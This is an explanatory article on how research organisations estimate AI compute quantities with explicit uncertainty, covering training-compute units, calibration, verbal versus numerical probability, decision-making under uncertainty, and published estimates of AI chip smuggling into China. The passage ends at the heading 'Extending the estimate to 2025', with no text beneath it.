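# Quantitative forecasting and explicit uncertainty in policy research on AI and compute

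## The basic terms of compute and of uncertain estimates

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, or the chips that supply it. Governments now regulate it. The United States restricts who may buy advanced AI chips, and the European Union places duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Energy planners also have to plan for the electricity that new data centres will need. Most of the quantities behind these decisions are not public. Chip makers rarely publish sales by product, AI developers often don't disclose the size of their training runs, and smugglers don't declare their goods. A small group of research organisations therefore estimates these quantities, and many of the estimates include a range and the probability that it contains the true value.

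### Units of compute

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, so its unit is FLOP. A chip's speed is the rate at which it performs them, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Developers often leave the total out of their papers. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, gives two main ways to work it out. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice (typically 30–50% in large runs). For example, OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s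 and a day has 86,400 seconds, so with an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The other way is to count the arithmetic that the model's design requires. For most language models this reduces to

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text, counted again each time the model passes over them. The 6 has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs twice as much again. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch prefers this method where the design is public, because utilisation is often a guess. If a developer discloses neither hardware nor design, Epoch can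 still compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows, which is cruder.

Epoch grades its confidence in each entry. Each grade stands for a 90% interval, a range that Epoch believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry.

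Chips also need a common unit, because a simple count gives old and new chips equal weight. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given set of chips in processing speed. Epoch AI compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates one H100e with about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. On the same measure, Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates a Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese firm Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e.

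The H100e unit leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which both matter a great deal for running models. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An estimate based on H100e alone would therefore understate growth in the number of agents a country can run.

### Three kinds of policy

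Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries. They have covered advanced AI chips broadly since October 2022. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the US government tightened them in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20 (a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market) and partly loosened them later that year. Judging these rules requires knowing how many H100e are in China and how many legal imports, domestic production and smuggling each add.

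Training-compute thresholds apply to models rather than chips. A threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model, such as 10^25 in the EU AI Act. A regulator therefore has to know the training compute of individual models and how many will exceed the threshold.

Decisions about electricity supply and data centres depend on power draw, measured in watts. Epoch AI estimates that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts and that total AI data centre capacity in late 2025 was tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. An H100 draws 700 watts. To estimate the power a site needs per chip, Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, using its values for 2025. A site with 100,000 H100s then needs about 138 megawatts. The 1.08 figure is based on Google's disclosures, and a less efficient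 building would need more power.

### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI's income comes from donations and paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Epoch AI (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the energy nonprofit EPRI among its clients of the previous year, and reports consulting for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office.

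The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford and depends mainly on philanthropic grants. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, funded by foundations, companies and governments. The Institute for Progress, also in Washington, works on science and innovation policy and relies on philanthropy. RAND is a much larger nonprofit whose main clients are US government agencies. The Forecasting Research Institute, funded largely by grants, runs and studies forecasting tournaments.

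These six organisations are less independent of one another than they may appear. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) has made grants to all of them. They also share data. Staff at GovAI, CNAS and the Institute for Progress told Epoch AI that they regularly cite or draw on its work. When two of the organisations arrive at similar numbers, it is worth checking whether both used the same data.

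### From factors to an interval

When researchers cannot count something directly, they split it into factors that are easier to estimate. Training compute, for instance, is the number of chips times their effective speed times the duration of the run. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to using more chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to better chips.

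The author then assigns each factor a probability distribution. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that are uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, and it never produces a negative number of chips. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution. The median estimate is the middle result when they are sorted by size, and the author considers it equally likely to be too high or too low. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

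Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market has about 100 sellers of banned chips and that each sells about 1,000 chips a year. Both figures are uncertain by a factor of 3, so the 90% intervals are 33 to 300 sellers and 333 to 3,000 chips. The median for the total is 100,000 chips a year. If the two figures are independent, multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives too wide a range, 11,000 to 900,000, because both figures would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and independent uncertainties add like the sides of a right triangle, so two equal ones combine to √2 ≈ 1.41 times one of them. The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of 3^1.41, or about 4.7, and its 90% interval is 21,000 to 473,000. The wider range, a factor of 9 each way, would be a 98% interval.

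The assumption that factors are independent is often doubtful. If demand surges, there may be more sellers and each may also sell more. Correlation measures how closely two factors move together on a scale from −1 to 1, and is 0 for independent factors. If two factors are each uncertain by a factor of 3 and their logarithms have correlation ρ, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√(2 + 2ρ).

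| Correlation | Factor of uncertainty | 90% interval | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 3.0 | 33,000–300,000 | 125,000 |
| 0 | 4.7 | 21,000–473,000 | 156,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 15,000–671,000 | 195,000 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 11,000–900,000 | 244,000 |

The median is 100,000 in every row, but the mean is always higher. The total cannot drop below zero, so draws below the median are within 100,000 of it, while draws above it can exceed it by several hundred thousand. How far they exceed it affects the mean but not the median. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. In the independent case, σ is 0.94 and the multiplier is 1.56, so "the central estimate" from the same simulation could be 100,000 if it refers to the median or about 156,000 if it refers to the mean.

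Correlation also affects the uncertainty of sums. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling into China, divides 2025 into three periods. If the periods were drawn independently, a high value in one would tend to cancel a low value in another, and the total for 2025 would look more certain than the total for 2024 merely because of the split. Epoch therefore applied one shared random shock to all three periods and set its size so that the two years had the same spread.

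The same arithmetic converts a confidence grade into the probability that a model exceeds a legal threshold. The model above has an estimated 6 × 10^24 FLOP, uncertain by a factor of 3. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the model has roughly a 22% chance of exceeding the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

An interval covers only the uncertainties that its author modeled. For Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, Epoch AI assumed about 200,000 units of the 910B and 600,000 of the newer 910C, added ranges for unit counts and chip speeds, and estimated 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's analysts, however, had estimated 350,000 of each chip, according to You and colleagues. At Epoch's own conversion rates, that makes about 390,000 H100e, which is outside the interval. Epoch had a reason to rely on a different firm, SemiAnalysis, whose figures were far more detailed. Still, the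 interval does not span expert disagreement, and it looks somewhat narrow.

### Five kinds of estimate

Some estimates with ranges are measurements of the present. They concern something that already has a true value, even if nobody knows it, such as how many chips Nvidia has shipped. They can sometimes be checked against outside evidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipments of 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model, which works from revenue and prices, gave 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.54 million for Blackwell, the latter about 15% too low. The Hopper match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because Epoch had adjusted its Hopper prices partly in light of the same disclosure.

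A forecast is a claim about what will actually happen, including the effects of any new laws or accidents. For example, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts with 90% confidence that there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A conditional forecast describes what would follow if a given policy or event occurred. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* addresses such a question. If the government chooses a different policy, no one can check whether the forecast was right. Strictly speaking, plain extrapolations are also conditional. Epoch AI's projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 depends on current trends continuing.

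A scenario is a description of a possible future used for planning, with or without a probability attached. A grid operator may prepare for a high-demand scenario that it considers unlikely, because a shortage would cost more than spare capacity. A feasibility limit is the most that physical or economic constraints allow. A report on AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, partly addresses such limits. According to Epoch AI, the report examined possible bottlenecks to larger training runs and found that they could likely be overcome. Even if runs of that size are feasible, no one may choose to pay for them, so a feasibility limit quoted as a prediction will usually be too high.

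### Calibration, the Brier score and backtests

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the events to which they assign a probability of 80% happen, and about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. For each yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Imagine ten questions, of which five turn out "yes":

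| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% on all ten | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 80% on five (four happen), 20% on five (one happens) | Yes | 0.16 |
| C | 95% and 5% on the same two groups | No | 0.18 |

B's forecasts are off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so B's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. C sorts the questions exactly as B does but is penalized for overconfidence on the two misses. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts provide no information.

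Such scores need many resolved questions, and there are few in compute policy. If a calibrated forecaster gives seven independent 90% intervals, all seven will contain the true values only 48% of the time. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time will still get six or seven right in about a third of cases. Some quantities, especially the number of smuggled chips, may never be verified.

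A backtest, which runs the forecasting model on past years and compares its output with what happened, is a partial substitute. A model is flawed if it cannot reproduce the past or if its intervals repeatedly miss the actual values. Passing a backtest proves much less, because the modeller already knows the past and may have chosen the method for its fit, a handful of years provides little independent data, and past data doesn't include the next change in export rules or training methods.

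Forecasts published in advance are a harder test. In April 2024, Rahman, Owen and You wrote in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. The first model that Epoch AI later placed above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

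## Why research organisations put numbers on policy questions

Research organisations prefer to answer policy questions with a number and a range, partly because verbal answers can be too vague to be useful. Saying that "probably a large number" of chips are smuggled will rarely turn out to be wrong, but it tells readers little, and they may interpret it differently. With a numerical estimate, others can also check its accuracy later, trace its uncertainty to a particular input, and see where it differs from a rival estimate. Most of the evidence for and against the practice comes from intelligence analysis and official statistics, where people have argued about it for decades.

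### One phrase, many probabilities

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that had worked on the text, recalled in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official soon asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. Because the wording was so vague, they had approved it without noticing that they disagreed.

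Kent and a colleague responded with a table of odds. They first tried eleven phrases, but found the distinctions sharper than the evidence could justify, and settled on five. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Kent himself used "unlikely" inconsistently. He listed it as a synonym of "probably not", which meant about 30% in the table, but told readers it meant one chance in four.

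Other phrases caused the same problem. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey in which respondents broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed widely about others. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts a case with worse consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

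### How official bodies express uncertainty

US intelligence agencies now have a common vocabulary. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), in its 2015 version, divides the range from 1% to 99% into seven bands, and "likely" means 55–80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a scale of its own, on which "likely" means at least 66%. Its terms also overlap, so a "very likely" outcome (at least 90%) is "likely" too. The same probability can therefore go by different names:

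| Probability | ICD 203 | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 60% | Likely | About as likely as not, or more likely than not |
| 85% | Very likely | Likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Extremely likely |

Both bodies distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. One can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, but published assessments have not always kept the two distinct. In January 2017, the intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included a scale of likelihood terms but, as Friedman and colleagues point out, used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald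 Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or the evidence weaker.

The IPCC gives readers a quantity, a probability and a judgment of the evidence, which is more than most compute estimates provide. Its 2021 report on climate science gives a "likely" range of 2.5–4 °C for the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and rates this "high confidence" based on the amount of evidence and the agreement among studies. Readers can still misinterpret terms such as "likely". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested alternative scales built from evidence about how people interpret these terms. Readers understood them better than the scales used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence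 Council and UK Defence Intelligence.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The report gives no probabilities for these scenarios. This may fairly reflect how far experts disagree, but a government that has to set a budget must then estimate the probabilities itself.

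### Scores, inputs and disagreements

Yugoslavia was not attacked in 1951. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Kent's private estimate of 65% scores 0.42, the most doubtful board member's 20% scores 0.04, and the most worried member's 80% scores 0.64. "A serious possibility" can't be scored, because nobody can say what probability it meant. One question is weak evidence of anyone's skill, but scores over many questions show whose judgment deserves more weight. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) argue on these grounds for numerical forecasts in policy debates in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, since vague predictions let everyone claim afterwards to have been right.

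When an estimate is a product of factors, quantifying the uncertainty in each one also helps researchers see where more research would help. For example, if the number of sellers in the invented market for banned chips were uncertain by a factor of 3, the number of chips per seller by a factor of only 1.2, and the two were independent, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 3.05. Learning the exact number of chips per seller would reduce this only to 3.0, which is hardly worth paying for, while learning the exact number of sellers would reduce it to 1.2. A researcher who had described both factors only as "uncertain" might well have chosen to study chips per seller.

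Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. For example, Epoch AI and Bernstein differ by 36% on the total processing power of Huawei's 2025 chips, but by only 14% on the number of chips (800,000 and 700,000). More than half of the gap in processing power comes from the mix of the two chip models, because Bernstein assumed fewer of the faster one, the 910C. Evidence on that mix would therefore be useful to both sides.

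A single probability can reveal a disagreement, though it locates it less exactly. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the suspected compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". Under ICD 203, the deputy director would have written "likely" and the other analysts "unlikely", which sounds like a contradiction even though their estimates were only 20 points apart.

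### How much accuracy words lose

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The data covered 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers replaced each probability with the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into and recalculated the Brier scores. With three categories, for instance, everything above 67% became 83.3%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets. A higher score means lower accuracy. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

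| Categories | All forecasters | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven, as in ICD 203 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three, as in "high confidence" | 11.8% (7.3%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two, as in "we assess that" | 31.4% (22.1%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

For most forecasters, then, the ICD 203 scale reduces accuracy by less than 1%, which is a weak argument against using words. Cruder language causes serious losses, especially for good forecasters. This is partly because rounding adds the square of the rounding distance to a calibrated forecaster's expected score. Moving a forecast from 70% to 83.3% raises the expected score from 0.21 to about 0.228, or 8%. Moving one from 97% to 83.3% raises it from 0.029 to 0.048, or 65%. Superforecasters also started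 from very low scores (a median of 0.032), so small absolute losses are large as percentages.

These losses are a minimum in one respect, because the calculation assumes that every reader takes a word to mean the exact midpoint of its category, which Kent's board members did not do. However, the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed. The results held across the horizons in the data, but they can't show that someone forecasting AI in 2030 can make equally fine distinctions.

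Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what difference there is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance. The data partly support his doubt. On the average question, forecasts could be rounded to about six categories, each about 16 percentage points wide, with no detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster could use about eleven categories, each about 9 points wide. The ability to make these finer distinctions seems learnable, since an hour of training and working in teams both improved it, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

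### How officials respond to numbers

Intelligence agencies have often avoided percentages because they look too scientific. The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and the Defense Intelligence Agency ruled out percentages for likelihood in a 2015 memorandum. If the agencies are right, officials who see numbers are likely to act on them too readily.

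Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numerical probabilities make people more willing to act. They studied 407 national security officials, mostly military officers, and 1,458 members of the public recruited online. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, others that there was a 65% chance. Among the 208 officials in the main sample, numbers lowered support by 0.10 points, a statistically insignificant difference. Among the other 199, who saw only the hostage scenario, numbers lowered average support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised willingness to wait for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also made the online participants more cautious. The experiment therefore gives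 no sign that numbers push people into action, though more caution is not always better, since hostages may die during a delay.

In a second experiment, however, officials were less accurate when they used numbers. Participants estimated the probability that each of 35 statements about foreign affairs was true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a seven-word scale. The officials' Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages. They were also too certain, as their numerical answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for verbal ones. Converting the words into numbers in other ways reduced the gap in scores to between 6% and 11%, and the gap was not statistically significant among the more accurate half of participants.

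This finding need not contradict the tournament results, because the two studies measured different things. The tournament researchers made people's existing numerical forecasts less precise, and many of those people had training, practice and regular feedback. The officials were choosing a format for quick judgments, and a coarse scale kept them from giving extreme answers. Numbers are therefore likely to help most where forecasters practise and track their accuracy. Even a little training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the probability judgments of national security officials, in a study with 1,894 participants.

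A compute estimate usually comes from a model with documented inputs rather than a quick guess. Someone still has to choose the range for each input, often by judgment, and overconfidence can make those ranges too narrow.

### Whether ranges reduce trust

Scientists and officials sometimes leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In one example from the first experiment, participants read that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. One group saw only this figure, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the topics in that experiment, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of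 7 with the figure alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the fall for the verbal statement was statistically significant.

Pooling four experiments, the researchers found that ranges lowered trust slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal statements of uncertainty. Giving a range hardly changed trust in the people who had produced the numbers. The pattern also held for migration statistics, regardless of participants' views on immigration. In one experiment, however, a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number, which is a reason to publish both. In the fifth experiment, run in a live BBC News article, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust.

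AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That conclusion is slightly too strong for compute estimates, because the study participants were not policymakers and the statistics described the present or the past rather than the future. Several of the ranges were also narrow, about 5% either way in the first unemployment example, and some readers may well react differently to an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of three.

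### Credibility and lost caveats

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) argues that policy analysts often present firm conclusions that depend on poorly supported assumptions. A standard example is the official forecast of a bill's effect on the US budget deficit over the next decade, published as a single figure. Manski calls this "conventional certitude", because everyone agrees to treat the figure as accurate. In "duelling certitudes", rival analysts start from different assumptions and reach contradictory conclusions, each with full confidence. "Wishful extrapolation" applies a finding to new circumstances without good reason to think that it still holds. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) examines incentives that might justify the habit and finds that they do so in limited contexts at most.

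A range answers part of this criticism, but it doesn't help if it depends on an assumption nobody can defend. A 90% interval may then mislead more than a single figure, because the author appears to have dealt with the uncertainty. In the invented smuggling example with two equal factors, assuming perfect correlation instead of independence nearly doubles the top of the interval. Manski recommends starting with weak assumptions and showing how the answer narrows as they get stronger. An author who did this would publish both intervals and defend independence separately.

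Caveats also tend to disappear as others repeat a number. The original article in the BBC experiment reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, but left out the range around the new figure, 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers therefore couldn't tell that the change was smaller than the uncertainty in the level. News reports generally omit such ranges, as van der Bles and colleagues note. A research organisation can make the range harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the estimate, in the summary as well as the appendix. It can also round the estimate, since "about 500,000" looks less exact than 531,000. None of these experiments followed a number through several retellings, so it's unclear how much these steps help. Caveats expressed in words are lost just as easily. The Joint Chiefs' doubts about the Bay of Pigs disappeared in a single memorandum.

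### Using a range to make a decision

Suppose a regulator has to decide how many AI models it will be able to review next year. Each model it can't review does €3 million of harm, and each unused review slot costs €1 million. The forecast is that any number of models needing review from 0 to 200 is equally likely, so the median is 100. These numbers are invented.

The regulator should plan for 150 places, the 75th percentile of the forecast, rather than the median of 100. Each extra place saves €3 million if it is needed and wastes €1 million if it isn't. The first place beyond 100 has a 50% chance of being needed, so its expected saving is €1.5 million and its expected waste is €0.5 million. The regulator should keep adding places until that chance falls to 25%, at 150 places, where the expected saving (25% of €3 million) equals the expected waste (75% of €1 million).

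| Places | Expected cost of unused places | Expected cost of shortage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | €25 million | €75 million | €100 million |
| 150 | €56 million | €19 million | €75 million |
| 200 | €100 million | €0 | €100 million |

Preparing for the worst case is as expensive as planning for the median. In general, if a shortage is k times as bad as an equal surplus, the best plan is at the k/(k + 1) quantile of the distribution, which is the median only when k is 1. The regulator therefore needs more than a central estimate for this decision. It also has to choose k, which is partly a political judgment about how bad an unreviewed model would be.

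All of this assumes that the regulator trusts the forecast. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, without first deciding how probable each is. They then look for the conditions under which the plan fails, revise it and test it again. Planners have used the method for water supply in the American West, where experts disagree about the future climate. The method often leads to adaptive plans, such as starting small and committing to expand if demand passes a certain level.

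Analysts using the method often measure a plan's regret, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. With 150 places, the regulator's regret is €150 million if no models arrive and also €150 million if 200 arrive. Any other number of places has a higher regret in one of these cases. Minimising the largest regret therefore gives the same answer as the forecast, without using probabilities.

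But the agreement depends on which futures the analysts include. If someone adds a future with 400 models and considers it only 1% likely, the 75th percentile rises from 150 to about 152, while the plan with the smallest maximum regret doubles to 300 places. When analysts leave out probabilities, their choice of futures has much of the influence that probabilities would have had, and readers may find that choice harder to challenge than a stated 1%. RAND's analysts would tell the regulator that 150 places would be far too few if 400 models arrived, and ask what it would cost to be able to hire outside reviewers quickly, rather than apply the smallest-regret rule mechanically. The trajectories in the International AI Safety Report suit this kind of test, but nobody can calculate a 75th percentile from them.

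## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved restricted AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired the equivalent of perhaps 1.1 to 1.2 million H100s through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the country's total at the low end of the interval, a little over a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

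There is no customs count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from indictments, news investigations and online shop listings. The main estimates since 2023 build partly on one another, and several share an author.

### The forecasts of 2023

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for IAPS, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of restricted chips to reach China that year, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. They also forecast that about 5,500 chips would be smuggled in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, if people linked to China tried to smuggle on a large scale and the United States took no new measures to stop them. A CNAS paper from the same month gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, also assuming a concerted smuggling effort.

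Later estimates are far higher. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, above the top of the 2023 interval. The allegations in one criminal case alone are hard to reconcile with the 2023 median. US prosecutors say one group sent $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, or roughly 16,000 chips at the average price in Epoch AI's data.

The forecast missed partly because the rules changed. When Grunewald and Aird wrote, Chinese firms could still legally buy the A800 and H800, versions of Nvidia's best chips with slower connections between chips. The United States banned both later that month, which made smuggling more attractive. They had also lowered their forecast because they suspected moving chips in bulk is harder than it looks.

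### CNAS's two pathways

By 2025, journalists had found brokers in China who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. In the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) used the journalists' reports to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

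The model has two smuggling pathways. In the first, shell companies outside China buy small batches from resellers, relabel them and ship them to vendors in China. The annual total is the number of vendors times the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors and spoken to 25 of them, and the researchers' search of three Chinese websites found a similar number. The researchers assumed the true number could be half or double that, and set a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For sales per vendor, they assumed 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

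In the second pathway, smugglers run real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, order chips in bulk from server makers and send a portion to China. The researchers assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. A company that kept no chips would attract suspicion, because its data centre would use little power and have few customers.

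Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the first pathway was in use on a large scale and a 20% chance that both were. They assigned the other 5% to the possibility that the whole framework was wrong.

The first pathway is simple enough to recalculate by hand. The table is a reconstruction from the published inputs, not CNAS's own output. It treats both inputs as lognormal and the sales range as a 95% interval, as Epoch AI does. The last column is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

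| Quantity | Interval | Median | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors | 38–150 (90%) | 75 | 0.42 |
| Chips per vendor per year | 204–12,000 (95%) | 1,565 | 1.04 |
| Chips per year in total | 19,000–750,000 (90%) | 118,000 | 1.12 |

Each median is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range, and the total's σ is √(0.42² + 1.04²). The result is close to the CNAS figures that Epoch AI tabulates, which are 136,000 chips with an interval of 17,000 to 772,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from the cloud pathway. If that pathway's ranges are also lognormal 90% intervals, its median is about 63,000 chips, and including it with a 20% chance of being in use raises the overall median to roughly 140,000. If both pathways were certain to be in use, the median would be about 220,000.

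Almost all of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor. The estimated total is uncertain by a factor of 6.3 in either direction. Knowing the exact number of vendors would reduce that factor only to 5.5, while knowing the exact sales per vendor would reduce it to 2.

Sales per vendor is also the input with the weakest evidence. Grunewald and Fist report that the news stories imply an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, but they use this figure as the bottom of their range. If it were the true average, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year. They went higher because reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because large professional smugglers may avoid reporters. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. The median therefore depends on their judgment that a typical vendor sells about eight times the reported average.

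Their search of online shops gives some support for higher volumes. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the server listings averaged about 1,200 chips each and the individual chip listings about 400, which implies a total stock of about 100,000 chips. But some of the listings were probably fake, and stock on one day isn't the same as sales over a year.

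The paper's wording is sometimes firmer than its model supports. It says in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and in another that this is more likely than not. The reconstructed numbers give a probability of about 60%, which fits only the second wording.

Estimates of smuggled chips' share of China's compute have a similar problem. The paper estimates that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* gives Grunewald's estimate for the same year as between one-tenth and one-half of China's training capacity. The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but a reader of the magazine would take 10%, CNAS's median, to be the low end of the range.

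### Extending the estimate to 2025

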